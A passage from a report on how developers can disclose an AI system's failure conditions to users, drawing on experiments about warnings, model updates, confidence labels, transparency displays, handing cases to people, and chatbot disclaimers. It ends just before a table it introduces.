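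A partial list of an AI's failure conditions can be better than no list, even if people assume the AI is reliable in any condition the list leaves out. Suppose an AI is right on 30% of cases in each of two failure conditions and on 95% of all other cases. Each condition covers 10% of cases, and a person working alone is right on 70% of cases of every kind. With no list, people override the AI on a random fifth of cases, and 79.6% of final answers are right. If the developer names one of the two conditions, and people override the AI on every case in it and no others, 86% of final answers are right.

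| Cases | Right before the disclosure | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in the named condition | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 in the omitted condition | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 80 others | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| All 100 | 79.6 | 86.0 |

The disclosure prevents 7.2 errors in 100 cases and causes 0.8. It does more good than harm unless an error in the omitted condition is at least nine times as harmful as an error elsewhere. Such a difference is quite possible in medicine or driving. Developers should therefore search hardest for rare failures with serious consequences, because an overall accuracy score could rise even as those failures became more common.

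A developer can also avoid implying that the list is complete. The moderator's disclosure could continue, "The AI also mislabels about 1 in 22 longer reviews." If a model's named weaknesses account for only a small share of its errors, as with GPT-4o's single weak maths skill, the developer could state that share. Both statements can be calculated from the error figures, but a user test would be needed to show whether readers notice and understand them.

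### Warnings that affect the rest of the system

An accurate warning about one part of a system can disrupt how people use the other parts. In *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability* (Devlin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), 271 naval aviation trainees supervised several simulated drones for 42 minutes with the help of three automated systems. The researchers never told the trainees that the systems differed in reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that one system, the least reliable, might falter.

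After the alert, the trainees and that system performed better together. But overall performance didn't improve, because results with one of the other systems got worse. Devlin and colleagues conclude that such messages should also cover unintended effects on the rest of the work.

One explanation is that the alert made the trainees distrust all the automation, so they may have started to override a system that was working well. Another is that watching the weak system more closely left them less time for the others, so they could have missed errors or been slow to act elsewhere even if their trust had not changed.

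The right remedy depends on the explanation. If distrust spreads to the other systems, the developer should state in the warning that they are as reliable as before. If attention is the problem, that reassurance could make people watch the other systems even less, and the developer would do better to reduce the workload.

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the attention explanation. Participants monitored three or six simulated robots that sometimes strayed from their routes. When the screen showed explicit warnings about individual robots, people were more likely to fixate on them. This shows that alerts can capture attention, but not that they did so for the naval trainees.

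Simpler explanations could also explain the naval result. The trainees all appear to have received the alert, so there was no comparison group for the second half of the mission. Fatigue, practice or a harder run of events could have changed performance with any of the three systems. An experiment that gave the alert to only half the trainees would separate its effects from those of time.

People can distrust an AI on one type of input without distrusting it on others. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes experiments in which an AI's confidence figures were misleading for one type of input, and people's trust fell for that type. As few as five outputs with misleading confidence figures were enough to lower trust, and the effect lasted over later interactions. People learned which type to distrust from the AI's mistakes rather than from a warning.

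Expertise may also help. PsyPost reports on a study in which experienced fighter pilots working with drone swarms could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. The researchers were looking for a "pull-down effect", where one poor component lowers trust in the whole system, and the results suggest that experience can reduce it. There is less reason to expect novices to apply a warning only to the components it concerns.

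### Updates that move the errors

An accurate disclosure can become wrong when the developer updates the AI. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, what the doctor learned from the old one now leads her to follow its mistakes.

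The researchers tested this with Marvin, the AI on their simulated assembly line. Workers had 150 objects to inspect, and after the first 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new version failed only on some of the objects that the old version had got wrong, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it made errors on objects that the old version had handled correctly. Workers whose update introduced no new errors earned more than they would have without it, while those whose update did introduce new errors earned less, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

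Outdated knowledge can cost a worker money in the game, which pays 4 cents for accepting a right answer and deducts 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Suppose Marvin fails on 20 of 100 objects, all of one kind, and a worker knows which kind. She checks those and accepts the rest, earning $3.20. An update then cuts Marvin's errors to 15, all on objects of another kind. If she still checks only the first kind, she accepts all 15 wrong answers and loses 16 cents on each.

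| What the worker does after the update | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Learns the new weakness and checks only those objects | $3.40 |
| Accepts everything | $1.00 |
| Keeps checking the old kind and accepts the rest | $0.20 |

In this example, the worker who follows the old rule checks objects that Marvin now gets right and accepts all its new errors, so she does worse than a worker who knows nothing about Marvin's weaknesses. An outdated disclosure therefore combines an irrelevant condition with an omitted one.

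Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to measure how far an update avoids new errors:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the new version still gets everything right that the old one did. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every new model was better overall, but the scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

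Developers can train for compatibility. The researchers added an extra penalty, which they call dissonance, for errors on cases that the old model had handled correctly:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily during training. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. If an update adds no errors, a disclosure that was complete before the update may list conditions that no longer matter, but it is still complete.

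These were small models from 2019, and a developer who builds on another company's language model may have no control over its training. The developer can still easily compute the score by running both versions on the same test cases, which requires no access to the model's internals. The cases that only the old version got right are the first place to look for new failure conditions.

### Telling users that the AI has changed

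Users can't be expected to notice updates by themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with facial recognition software. In each of eight rounds, the software randomly used either an old model or a much better new one. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average, and the new one returned 20.

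People judged whether the model had changed since the previous round, and were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of rounds with one and about 62% of rounds without one. They still rated the new model as more accurate, so they noticed the quality of its results without recognising that a different system had produced them.

The better model helped them only a little. They found 63% of the true matches among its results, compared with 56% for the old model, and about 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. Believing that the model had changed also made little difference to how they worked.

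Users who are told about an update without details may form their own theories about how the models differ and when they fail. In a second study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models for two weeks. The researchers told them that one was new, but not how it differed. The users developed conflicting theories about which facial features each model used, and some suspected that the old one gave more weight to soldiers' caps. Some also thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

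People may also assume that any update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to correct this assumption. Participants watched a software agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected its moves. The researchers replaced the agent with the version that best matched the corrections, but this new version sometimes played worse. Before choosing between the old and new versions, participants saw them side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two scores differed most.

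The last of these significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed. The participants had shaped the update themselves, which may have made them unusually hopeful about it, but the method would be easy to use in a disclosure. A developer could show the moderator a few reviews that only the old version labels correctly and a few that only the new version does, instead of announcing that accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%.

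Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, discusses "update cards" that would inform users of changes in a model's accuracy, training data, biases and error boundaries. He doubts they would help much, because a developer who updates a system every other day couldn't keep them current, and because they would describe the model's general characteristics without explaining how its reasoning had changed.

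His first objection is serious. If a developer can't retest a named condition after each update, the disclosure should at least give the version and date of the last test. His second objection matters less for reliance, because the moderator only needs to know that the new version struggles with translated reviews and how often, not why. A card that names the conditions in which performance has improved or worsened would provide that information.

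*Update Opacity* (2026) extends the problem beyond the model to revised input data, new software dependencies, redesigned interfaces and altered oversight procedures, any of which can leave users with an outdated mental model. The cases the AI handles can change too. If the travel website starts to accept reviews in ten more languages, the moderator's old accuracy figures may no longer hold, even though the AI hasn't changed. Developers therefore need to recheck a disclosure whenever the system or its use changes substantially, as well as after retraining.

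### What sellers publish and what the law requires

Developers often describe their models' tests and limitations in documents called model cards. Hatherley suggests updating these cards after each change and highlighting what is new. But a seller decides what to look for and how prominently to report it, and may have reason to leave out weaknesses.

The cruise-control results suggest when an omission would be profitable for a seller. The idealised description produced slightly higher trust at the start, followed by a steady fall. A seller whose customers decide after a short demonstration could benefit from that early trust before the failures appear. A seller whose customers renew every year would lose more from the later fall in trust, provided that those customers can see the failures. Where users get no feedback, as with hotel reviews, sellers may never lose business over the omission.

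The European Union's AI Act limits this freedom for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires their providers to supply instructions that include the expected level of accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, which this report calls failure conditions.

The duty doesn't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates. The Act's other transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover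 matters such as telling people they are dealing with an AI, which doesn't help them judge its answers.

The high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems that public authorities use have separate provisions. Some older systems may therefore stay in use without the required instructions. The duty to provide instructions probably wouldn't apply to the AI that sorts hotel reviews, since its task isn't in any of the high-risk areas that Legal 500 lists.

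Even where Article 13 applies, a provider could comply and still leave users poorly informed. The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which then has to pass the relevant parts on to the people who make the decisions. A long list of every foreseeable circumstance might meet the legal requirement but make it hard for a recruiter or loan officer to find the few conditions they could act on.

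## Informing people before the work or during it

After deciding what to disclose, a developer has to decide when to disclose it. The hotel moderator could read about the problem with short reviews in a briefing on the first morning, discover it in a practice session, or see a note beside every short review during the work.

A briefing needs attention only once, but people then have to remember it. Weeks later, the moderator has to notice that a review is short and remember, without a reminder on the screen, that length matters and what to do about it. Drivers who read the manual for their cruise control tended to forget the limitations they never encountered.

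Practice gives people an experience to remember instead of a sentence, but they learn only from the cases that come up. One in ten of the moderator's reviews is short, and the AI mislabels 60% of those. If the moderator practices on ten random reviews, there is a 54% chance that none of them will be a short review with a wrong label.

A display puts the information next to the case, so people don't have to remember it. But they have to look at it every time, and reading it takes time away from the case.

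### A six-page card and a practice round

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared a briefing with practice in a simulated search mission. The 60 participants, university students and faculty, each flew one aircraft while an AI flew another. Each pair had four minutes to find out which targets on a map were hostile and what weapons those targets had. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range. The AI's aircraft could survive more damage than the person's, so it made sense to send the AI to identify the weapons.

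A third of the participants read a six-page document, similar to a model card, that explained how the AI planned its route and made decisions, and described its strengths and weaknesses. Another third had a practice round with the AI. The rest learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

The readers and the people who had practised were more likely than the others to send the AI after the weapons, and the readers adopted this strategy fastest. The differences were largest in the first two rounds. After that, the uninformed group began to work out the same strategy, so the document mainly saved people some trial and error.

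Informing people didn't raise their scores. The uninformed group averaged 1,275 points, the readers 1,287 and the people who had practised 1,295. A team could earn about 1,300 points by identifying every target and keeping the person's aircraft undamaged. It could earn more only by finishing early, which required the person to take some risks too. Many people who tried this lost more points than they gained, but the best players earned the bonuses for both an undamaged aircraft and an early finish. Most of the readers left all the risk to the AI and stayed near 1,300.

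Bowers and colleagues see this as too much caution. It may also have been an advantage, because the readers' scores varied less (standard deviation 140, against 236 and 253 in the other groups), although that difference was not statistically significant. An employer who cares more about avoiding aircraft losses than about getting the highest possible score might prefer the readers.

In interviews, people said they valued knowing how the AI chose its route and targets, and what it could do better or worse than they could. Most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during the game. Under one formula, the AI would favour a quarter of the map only if it contained at least seven more targets than any other quarter. In a quiz afterwards, 45% of people who had read the information knew whether six more would be enough, about the same as the 47% among those who had practised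 and not much better than the 30% among those who had done neither.

Eight of the 20 readers also said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the AI set its own priorities, because they had tried this when nothing was at stake. Six people in the other groups avoided that setting because they didn't understand it. However, the practice group reported more effort and frustration during the mission, and often misjudged how the AI chose between targets.

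Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with guided practice and free exploration. They didn't test the combination, but their results suggest how a developer could divide the material. The document should contain facts people might miss in a short practice session, such as the AI's greater resistance to damage. People can learn how the AI moves by watching it, and the developer can leave out the formulas.

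### Practice that makes the AI look worse

Practice can also mislead people. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a form of practice with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Some first worked through eight reviews as if debugging the AI. For each review, they saw the AI's label and, highlighted in colour, the ten words that had most influenced the AI. They corrected any colours that seemed wrong, judged whether the label was right, and then received feedback on both.

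He and colleagues hoped that the practice would teach people to question individual labels and explanations. But it improved neither people's estimates of the AI's performance nor their decisions about when to rely on it, and they relied on it less overall. The researchers suggest that people underestimated the AI because they saw its weaknesses early, and that overestimating their own ability may have made this worse.

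The choice of practice reviews could explain this result. To show the AI's strengths and weaknesses equally, the researchers chose four reviews that it had labelled correctly and four that it had labelled incorrectly. With only two possible labels, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who took these eight reviews as a fair sample had good reason to ignore the AI.

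The practice session showed people that the AI made mistakes but didn't teach them which kinds of reviews to doubt. This makes it closer to a vivid general warning than to Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions, so the result doesn't show that any mention of failure lowers reliance everywhere.

A small random set of practice cases may not include the failure condition at all, while a set that includes enough failures will exaggerate how common they are. Developers could address this by telling users how the cases were chosen and giving the real figure: "We picked these reviews to show you the AI's mistakes. In normal work, it labels 90 of every 100 correctly." Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, which used learned rules for onboarding, also gave accuracy figures alongside the examples. Developers would need to test with users whether a statement like this is enough to correct the impression left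 by four vivid mistakes.

### A short account of what the aid considers

A briefing can be much shorter than six pages. In the first of two experiments, Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship past another one while an automated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The rules for avoiding collisions favoured turning right, to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study by Wickens and colleagues, people often rejected the aid's advice to turn left, apparently because it broke this rule.

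Pharmer and colleagues added the rule to the aid's calculations and told participants that the aid now accounted for the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the route and the collision rules. A student who saw advice to turn left could then infer that the aid had accounted for the rule and that there were good reasons to break it.

Students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85%. A good disclosure should produce this pattern, but the evidence that the briefing caused it is weak because the results come from two separate studies. The aid's algorithm had also changed along with the instructions, so people may have responded to better advice.

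The size of the improvement is also unclear. Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier study's figure for left turns as 63% in their introduction, which would mean there was no improvement. They also conclude in one place that the ships passed at a safer distance than before, and in another that the distance was no safer.

The idea is still worth trying, because it takes only one sentence and addresses a specific doubt. Telling people what an AI leaves out could be just as useful. For example, a doctor who reads that an AI has no information about whether patients take their medication knows when to add her own information.

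### Showing the aid's reasoning during the work

Researchers often classify displays with the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe its three levels:

- Level 1 covers the automation's goals, its intentions and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind its advice.
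- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen if the person follows the advice, and how uncertain that is.

For a ship, Level 1 would be "turn left". Level 2 would be the reason, that a left turn keeps the ships farther apart. Level 3 would be a forecast that they will pass 400 metres apart, give or take 100. Displays usually show each level together with the ones below it.

Most of this information isn't about reliability. An explanation of why the aid recommends a left turn may help the navigator check that recommendation, but it doesn't show how often such recommendations are wrong.

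Gegoff and colleagues tested how well people do such checks. Their 193 participants each completed 120 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Conditions such as thunderstorms could change any of these. An aid recommended one vehicle, but it sometimes left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. Everyone saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw how it had calculated them, including a symbol for every condition it had included, so a missing symbol meant the aid had left that condition out.

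When the aid's recommendation was right, people who saw the calculations accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people who saw only the scores. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. The calculations helped most when the aid was only 65% reliable. People who used this aid without the calculations did worse on right recommendations than people whose aid was 90% reliable, but there was no significant difference between the two reliability levels among people who saw the calculations.

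The calculations didn't help people catch wrong recommendations, even though they made the errors visible. Among people who saw the calculations, those with the less reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, and those with the more reliable aid rejected 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect people examined the display less closely when the aid was usually right, but they didn't record where people looked, so they can't confirm this.

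*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports much the same result from a similar task with 131 students and an aid that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to 91%, while rejection of wrong advice stayed at 72% to 73%. Over 100 missions, that is about four more correct decisions, nearly all because students rejected correct advice less often. Students also reported a lower workload with the fuller display.

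These displays therefore seem to reduce under-reliance more than over-reliance. If users already accept too many wrong answers, explaining the AI's reasoning probably won't solve the problem.

Another option is to show people the situation instead of the reasoning. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. The AI advising them was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. One group saw the weather and other conditions before deciding, another saw a one-sentence reason for the AI's advice, and a third saw both. All three groups made the right decision about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for people who saw neither.

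People who saw only the reason switched to the AI's answer slightly more often, while those who saw the conditions were better at identifying when it failed. Two of the four groups came from earlier experiments, so other differences between the participants may partly explain the result. Still, it suggests a simple way to improve disclosures that list specific conditions. If the AI does badly on short reviews, for example, the developer can show the word count beside each review so the moderator doesn't have to estimate it.

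### Confidence figures beside each answer

A confidence figure for each case is the most direct reliability information a display can offer, but it didn't help in two of these experiments. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The figures had no significant effect on how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. Students who saw the figures followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

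The figures were a poor guide to the aid's real accuracy:

| Confidence on the screen | Turn recommendations | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% |
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% |

The aid's accuracy varied by about 40 percentage points, but its stated confidence varied by no more than 15. A student who saw "78%" couldn't have guessed that recommendations with figures like that were never wrong. The figures may also have added little to what students could see for themselves. Across both groups, students followed the aid on 81% of the easiest problems and 64% of the hardest, so they already relied on it less where it was less accurate.

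In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Poor calibration can't explain this result, because the aid was right at exactly those rates.

Participants did use the labels. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted correct advice more often (91% of the time instead of 87%) but caught fewer of its errors (64% instead of 74%). The two labels were equally common, so the changes roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues also expected low confidence to prompt people to study the aid's reasoning more closely, making the two kinds of information more useful together, but they found no sign of this.

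Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. Their 184 participants attempted 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had been right on about 26% of the puzzles.

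Fregosi and colleagues call the label calibrated on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The label was miscalibrated on seven, where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. After participants saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

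Misleading labels increased both kinds of error. Fregosi and colleagues used two indices on which a value above 1 means that people made a mistake more often than they avoided it. Between calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles, the index for giving up a right answer after wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and the index for keeping a wrong answer after right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. The last figure means that when the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept their own.

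### Why the confidence results differ

The three experiments look contradictory, but they differ in what the labels could add and in what the researchers compared.

| Task | AI right at high confidence | AI right at low confidence | People alone | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering ships | 100% | 59% | Not measured | None, compared with people who saw no confidence figures |
| Choosing vehicles | 90% | 60% | About 83% | None, compared with people who saw no labels |
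| Puzzles, calibrated labels | 100% | 0% | About 26% | 20 points, compared with the same people's first answers |
| Puzzles, miscalibrated labels | 0% | 100% | About 26% | 2 points, compared with the same people's first answers |

Low-confidence cases are like a failure condition that the software detects for the user, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If the AI is less accurate than the person on those cases and more accurate on the rest, the person should follow it only when its confidence is high. How much this helps depends on what the person would do without the confidence labels. Someone who would always follow the AI gains only on the low-confidence cases, and someone who would always work alone gains only on the high-confidence ones.

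In the vehicle task, half the cases had low confidence. People were right on about 83% of practice missions without the aid. At that rate, using the labels in this way would have given them 86.5% accuracy, which is 11.5 points higher than always following the aid but only 3.5 points higher than ignoring it. Even without labels, people caught almost three-quarters of the aid's errors and made the right choice on about 84% of missions, so using the labels this way would have added only about 2.5 points.

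The puzzles left much more room for improvement than the vehicle task. People who are right about a quarter of the time can gain a lot from an AI that is right whenever its confidence is high. They also couldn't easily check the AI's answers, whereas the vehicle task showed all the necessary information on screen.

The comparison also overstates how much adding confidence labels would help on the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without labels. Some of the 20-point rise must have come from the answers themselves, because people would have accepted some right answers anyway. The calibrated puzzles were also, by definition, the ones on which the label guided people correctly. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have mattered too.

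Eight of the labels were helpful and seven were misleading, so over the whole session they carried almost no information, but people followed them anyway. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that confidence labels influence people whether or not the labels are reliable, and weaker evidence about how much good labels would help.

Other studies fit this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which showing pilots an aid's confidence made them less likely to follow its wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all its low-confidence advice, and some said they did. Confidence figures also helped people accept right answers more often in Behzad and colleagues' study. Confidence figures are therefore most useful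 when low-confidence answers are clearly worse than people's own and high-confidence answers are clearly better.

A developer could warn people that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues recommend that AI systems communicate how well calibrated they are, but their experiment didn't test this. People who are warned still have to guess how far to adjust each confidence figure, and in which direction.

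Developers who have test cases with known answers can correct the figures instead. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this for GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that statements were true. They sorted the estimates into 200 groups and replaced each estimate with the share of true statements in its group. For the ship aid, the same method would have replaced "78%" with a figure close to 100%.

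### Sending cases to people instead of informing them

With briefings, practice and displays, people still have to combine the AI's answer with their own judgement on every case. Agarwal and colleagues studied an alternative in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest.

To find out where to draw the line, they first showed 1,501 people GPT-4o's corrected probability for each of 30 statements. The statements came from a fact-checking database based on Wikipedia, and people could search the web before deciding whether each one was true. If x is the probability that a statement is true, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers measured how often people were right at each value of x, which they write as V(x). The rule is then:

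let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and otherwise ask a person

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added a lot. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people who could see that figure did worse than the AI alone because they sometimes overrode its answer.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new people. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

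| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | A low, middle or high probability | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the average probability for the cases they receive | 74.7% |

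Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added another 2.6 points. Showing people its probability for the remaining cases then made little difference (p = 0.44), because the AI was of little help on those cases.

The third row is useful to developers who can't automate any decisions. The three-level signal worked as well as an exact probability, so an effective display doesn't need precise confidence figures. But the three levels were calibrated probabilities, so the result doesn't show that vague words would work as well.

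Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made poor use of the AI's probabilities mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. When people said that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. According to the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. This supports the earlier suspicion that people in the loan study underused an accurate AI because they overrated themselves.

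People also put in less effort when the AI seemed certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. The researchers estimated that this had only a small effect on the quality of people's own judgements.

The case for informing people about every answer weakens as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of the same statements. Based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, the researchers estimate that people who saw Sol's probability for every statement would be right on 83.0%. If Sol decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the other 13.9%, accuracy would be 86.7%, 0.3 percentage points higher than Sol alone. The same rule sent 45.5% of cases to people when the AI was GPT-4o.

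These are projections, and people who know they are working with a stronger AI may respond differently. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

The greatest danger of this arrangement is that nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident, so if it is often confident and wrong about one kind of case, those errors go uncaught. Good calibration doesn't rule this out, because a stated confidence of 95% can be right on average and still be far too high for a small group of cases. Developers therefore still need to search for the conditions under which the AI fails, but they can use what they find to decide whether the AI or a person handles each case.

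In the batch of 100 hotel reviews, the AI could label the 90 longer ones, getting 86 right, and send the 10 short ones to the moderator, who would get 8 right. The total would be 94, the same as if the moderator reviewed everything and made perfect use of the disclosure. The moderator would do a tenth of the work and wouldn't need to remember the disclosure.

This is possible only if software can recognise the condition and the organisation is willing to let the AI decide some cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings, possibly including fact-checking, society may prefer people to make the final decision. Letting the AI decide alone is also a problem when people know things that it doesn't, because they can't correct a confident error on a case they never see.

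## Disclosures by chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A developer whose AI only sorts hotel reviews can use a simple rule, such as sending short reviews to a person. Such a rule rarely works for a general-purpose assistant, because the same system checks grammar, plans holidays and answers medical questions, sometimes in one conversation. Its developer also can't measure how well people would do without the assistant on everything they might ask.

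Common sense is a poor guide to a chatbot's reliability. Someone who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too, but a language model can succeed at tasks that people find hard and still fail at ones they find easy (for earlier models, counting the letters in a word). Researchers call this uneven ability a "jagged frontier". Frequent updates also change which tasks a model fails at. Chatbots have an advantage over older aids because users can ask them how reliable they are, and they can express doubt in the middle of an answer.

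### Standing disclaimers and system cards

Most users see only a standing disclaimer, a general warning that stays on the screen whatever they ask. In January 2025, Gemini's landing page read "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of examples for designers. ChatGPT's standard warning also says it can make mistakes, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice.

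Terms of use can be blunter. TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs* quotes Copilot's terms, apparently last updated in October 2025, which describe the assistant as "for entertainment purposes only". This warning is little help to someone using Copilot to prepare a budget, and is probably meant to limit liability. A disclaimer may not do much to limit liability either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

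Few people could follow a standing disclaimer's advice to double-check everything, and the disclaimer doesn't identify which kinds of answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose someone gets 20 answers a day, one of them is wrong, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take an hour a day to find one error. If three-quarters of the errors fell in a recognisable group that made up a fifth of the answers, the user could catch most errors by checking only that group, which would take 12 minutes a day.

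The disclaimer reaches nearly everyone but doesn't distinguish between answers. Developers provide far more detail in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. A system card can run to more than 100 pages, mostly about safety tests and benchmark scores, and may distinguish between many kinds of task. But a score on a fixed set of exam questions doesn't tell someone whether to trust an answer about their tax return, and few of the people who rely on the model's answers will read the card. Its main readers are researchers, policymakers and companies that build on the model.

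### Experiments with disclaimers

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues describe a spring 2024 experiment with 199 students on a university databases course in Canada. The students could consult a tutor based on GPT-4 while doing an assignment. For some students, the tutor ended its messages with a reminder such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem". The researchers also varied what students read beforehand. One group read the tutor's full system prompt, the instructions that govern how it behaves. Another read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text.

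Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. Their revisions lowered their marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 for students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because they explained their thinking more.

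Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers improved students' performance, but a p-value of 0.06 is too weak to support that conclusion. Even if the difference is real, it can't show whether the reminders would also have discouraged people from following good advice, because the tutor's advice on this question was bad on average. Vicente and Matute's experiments have the same limitation.

Reading the system prompt or the summary didn't affect students' marks. Neither covered when the tutor tended to be wrong, so they gave students no reason to doubt particular answers. They may have raised students' expectations, since students who read either one lowered their ratings of the tutor's helpfulness more after using it (by 1.28 points, against 0.83 for other students, p = 0.05). But the full prompt had some benefits. Students who read it were less likely to paste in the question unchanged, and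 their confidence rose less.

When the researchers asked students what else they would have liked to know, many wanted information about reliability, including accuracy statistics, the course topics the tutor covered and a confidence figure for each answer. Others wanted somebody else to take responsibility for checking, and one asked for a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's fault.

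A larger experiment measured the effect on reliance separately for good and bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made sure the advice was wrong half the time.

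One group saw the advice alone, another saw it with a disclaimer almost identical to the one used in the classroom, and a third saw it with red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth group read an argument for an answer that did not state the answer itself. The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

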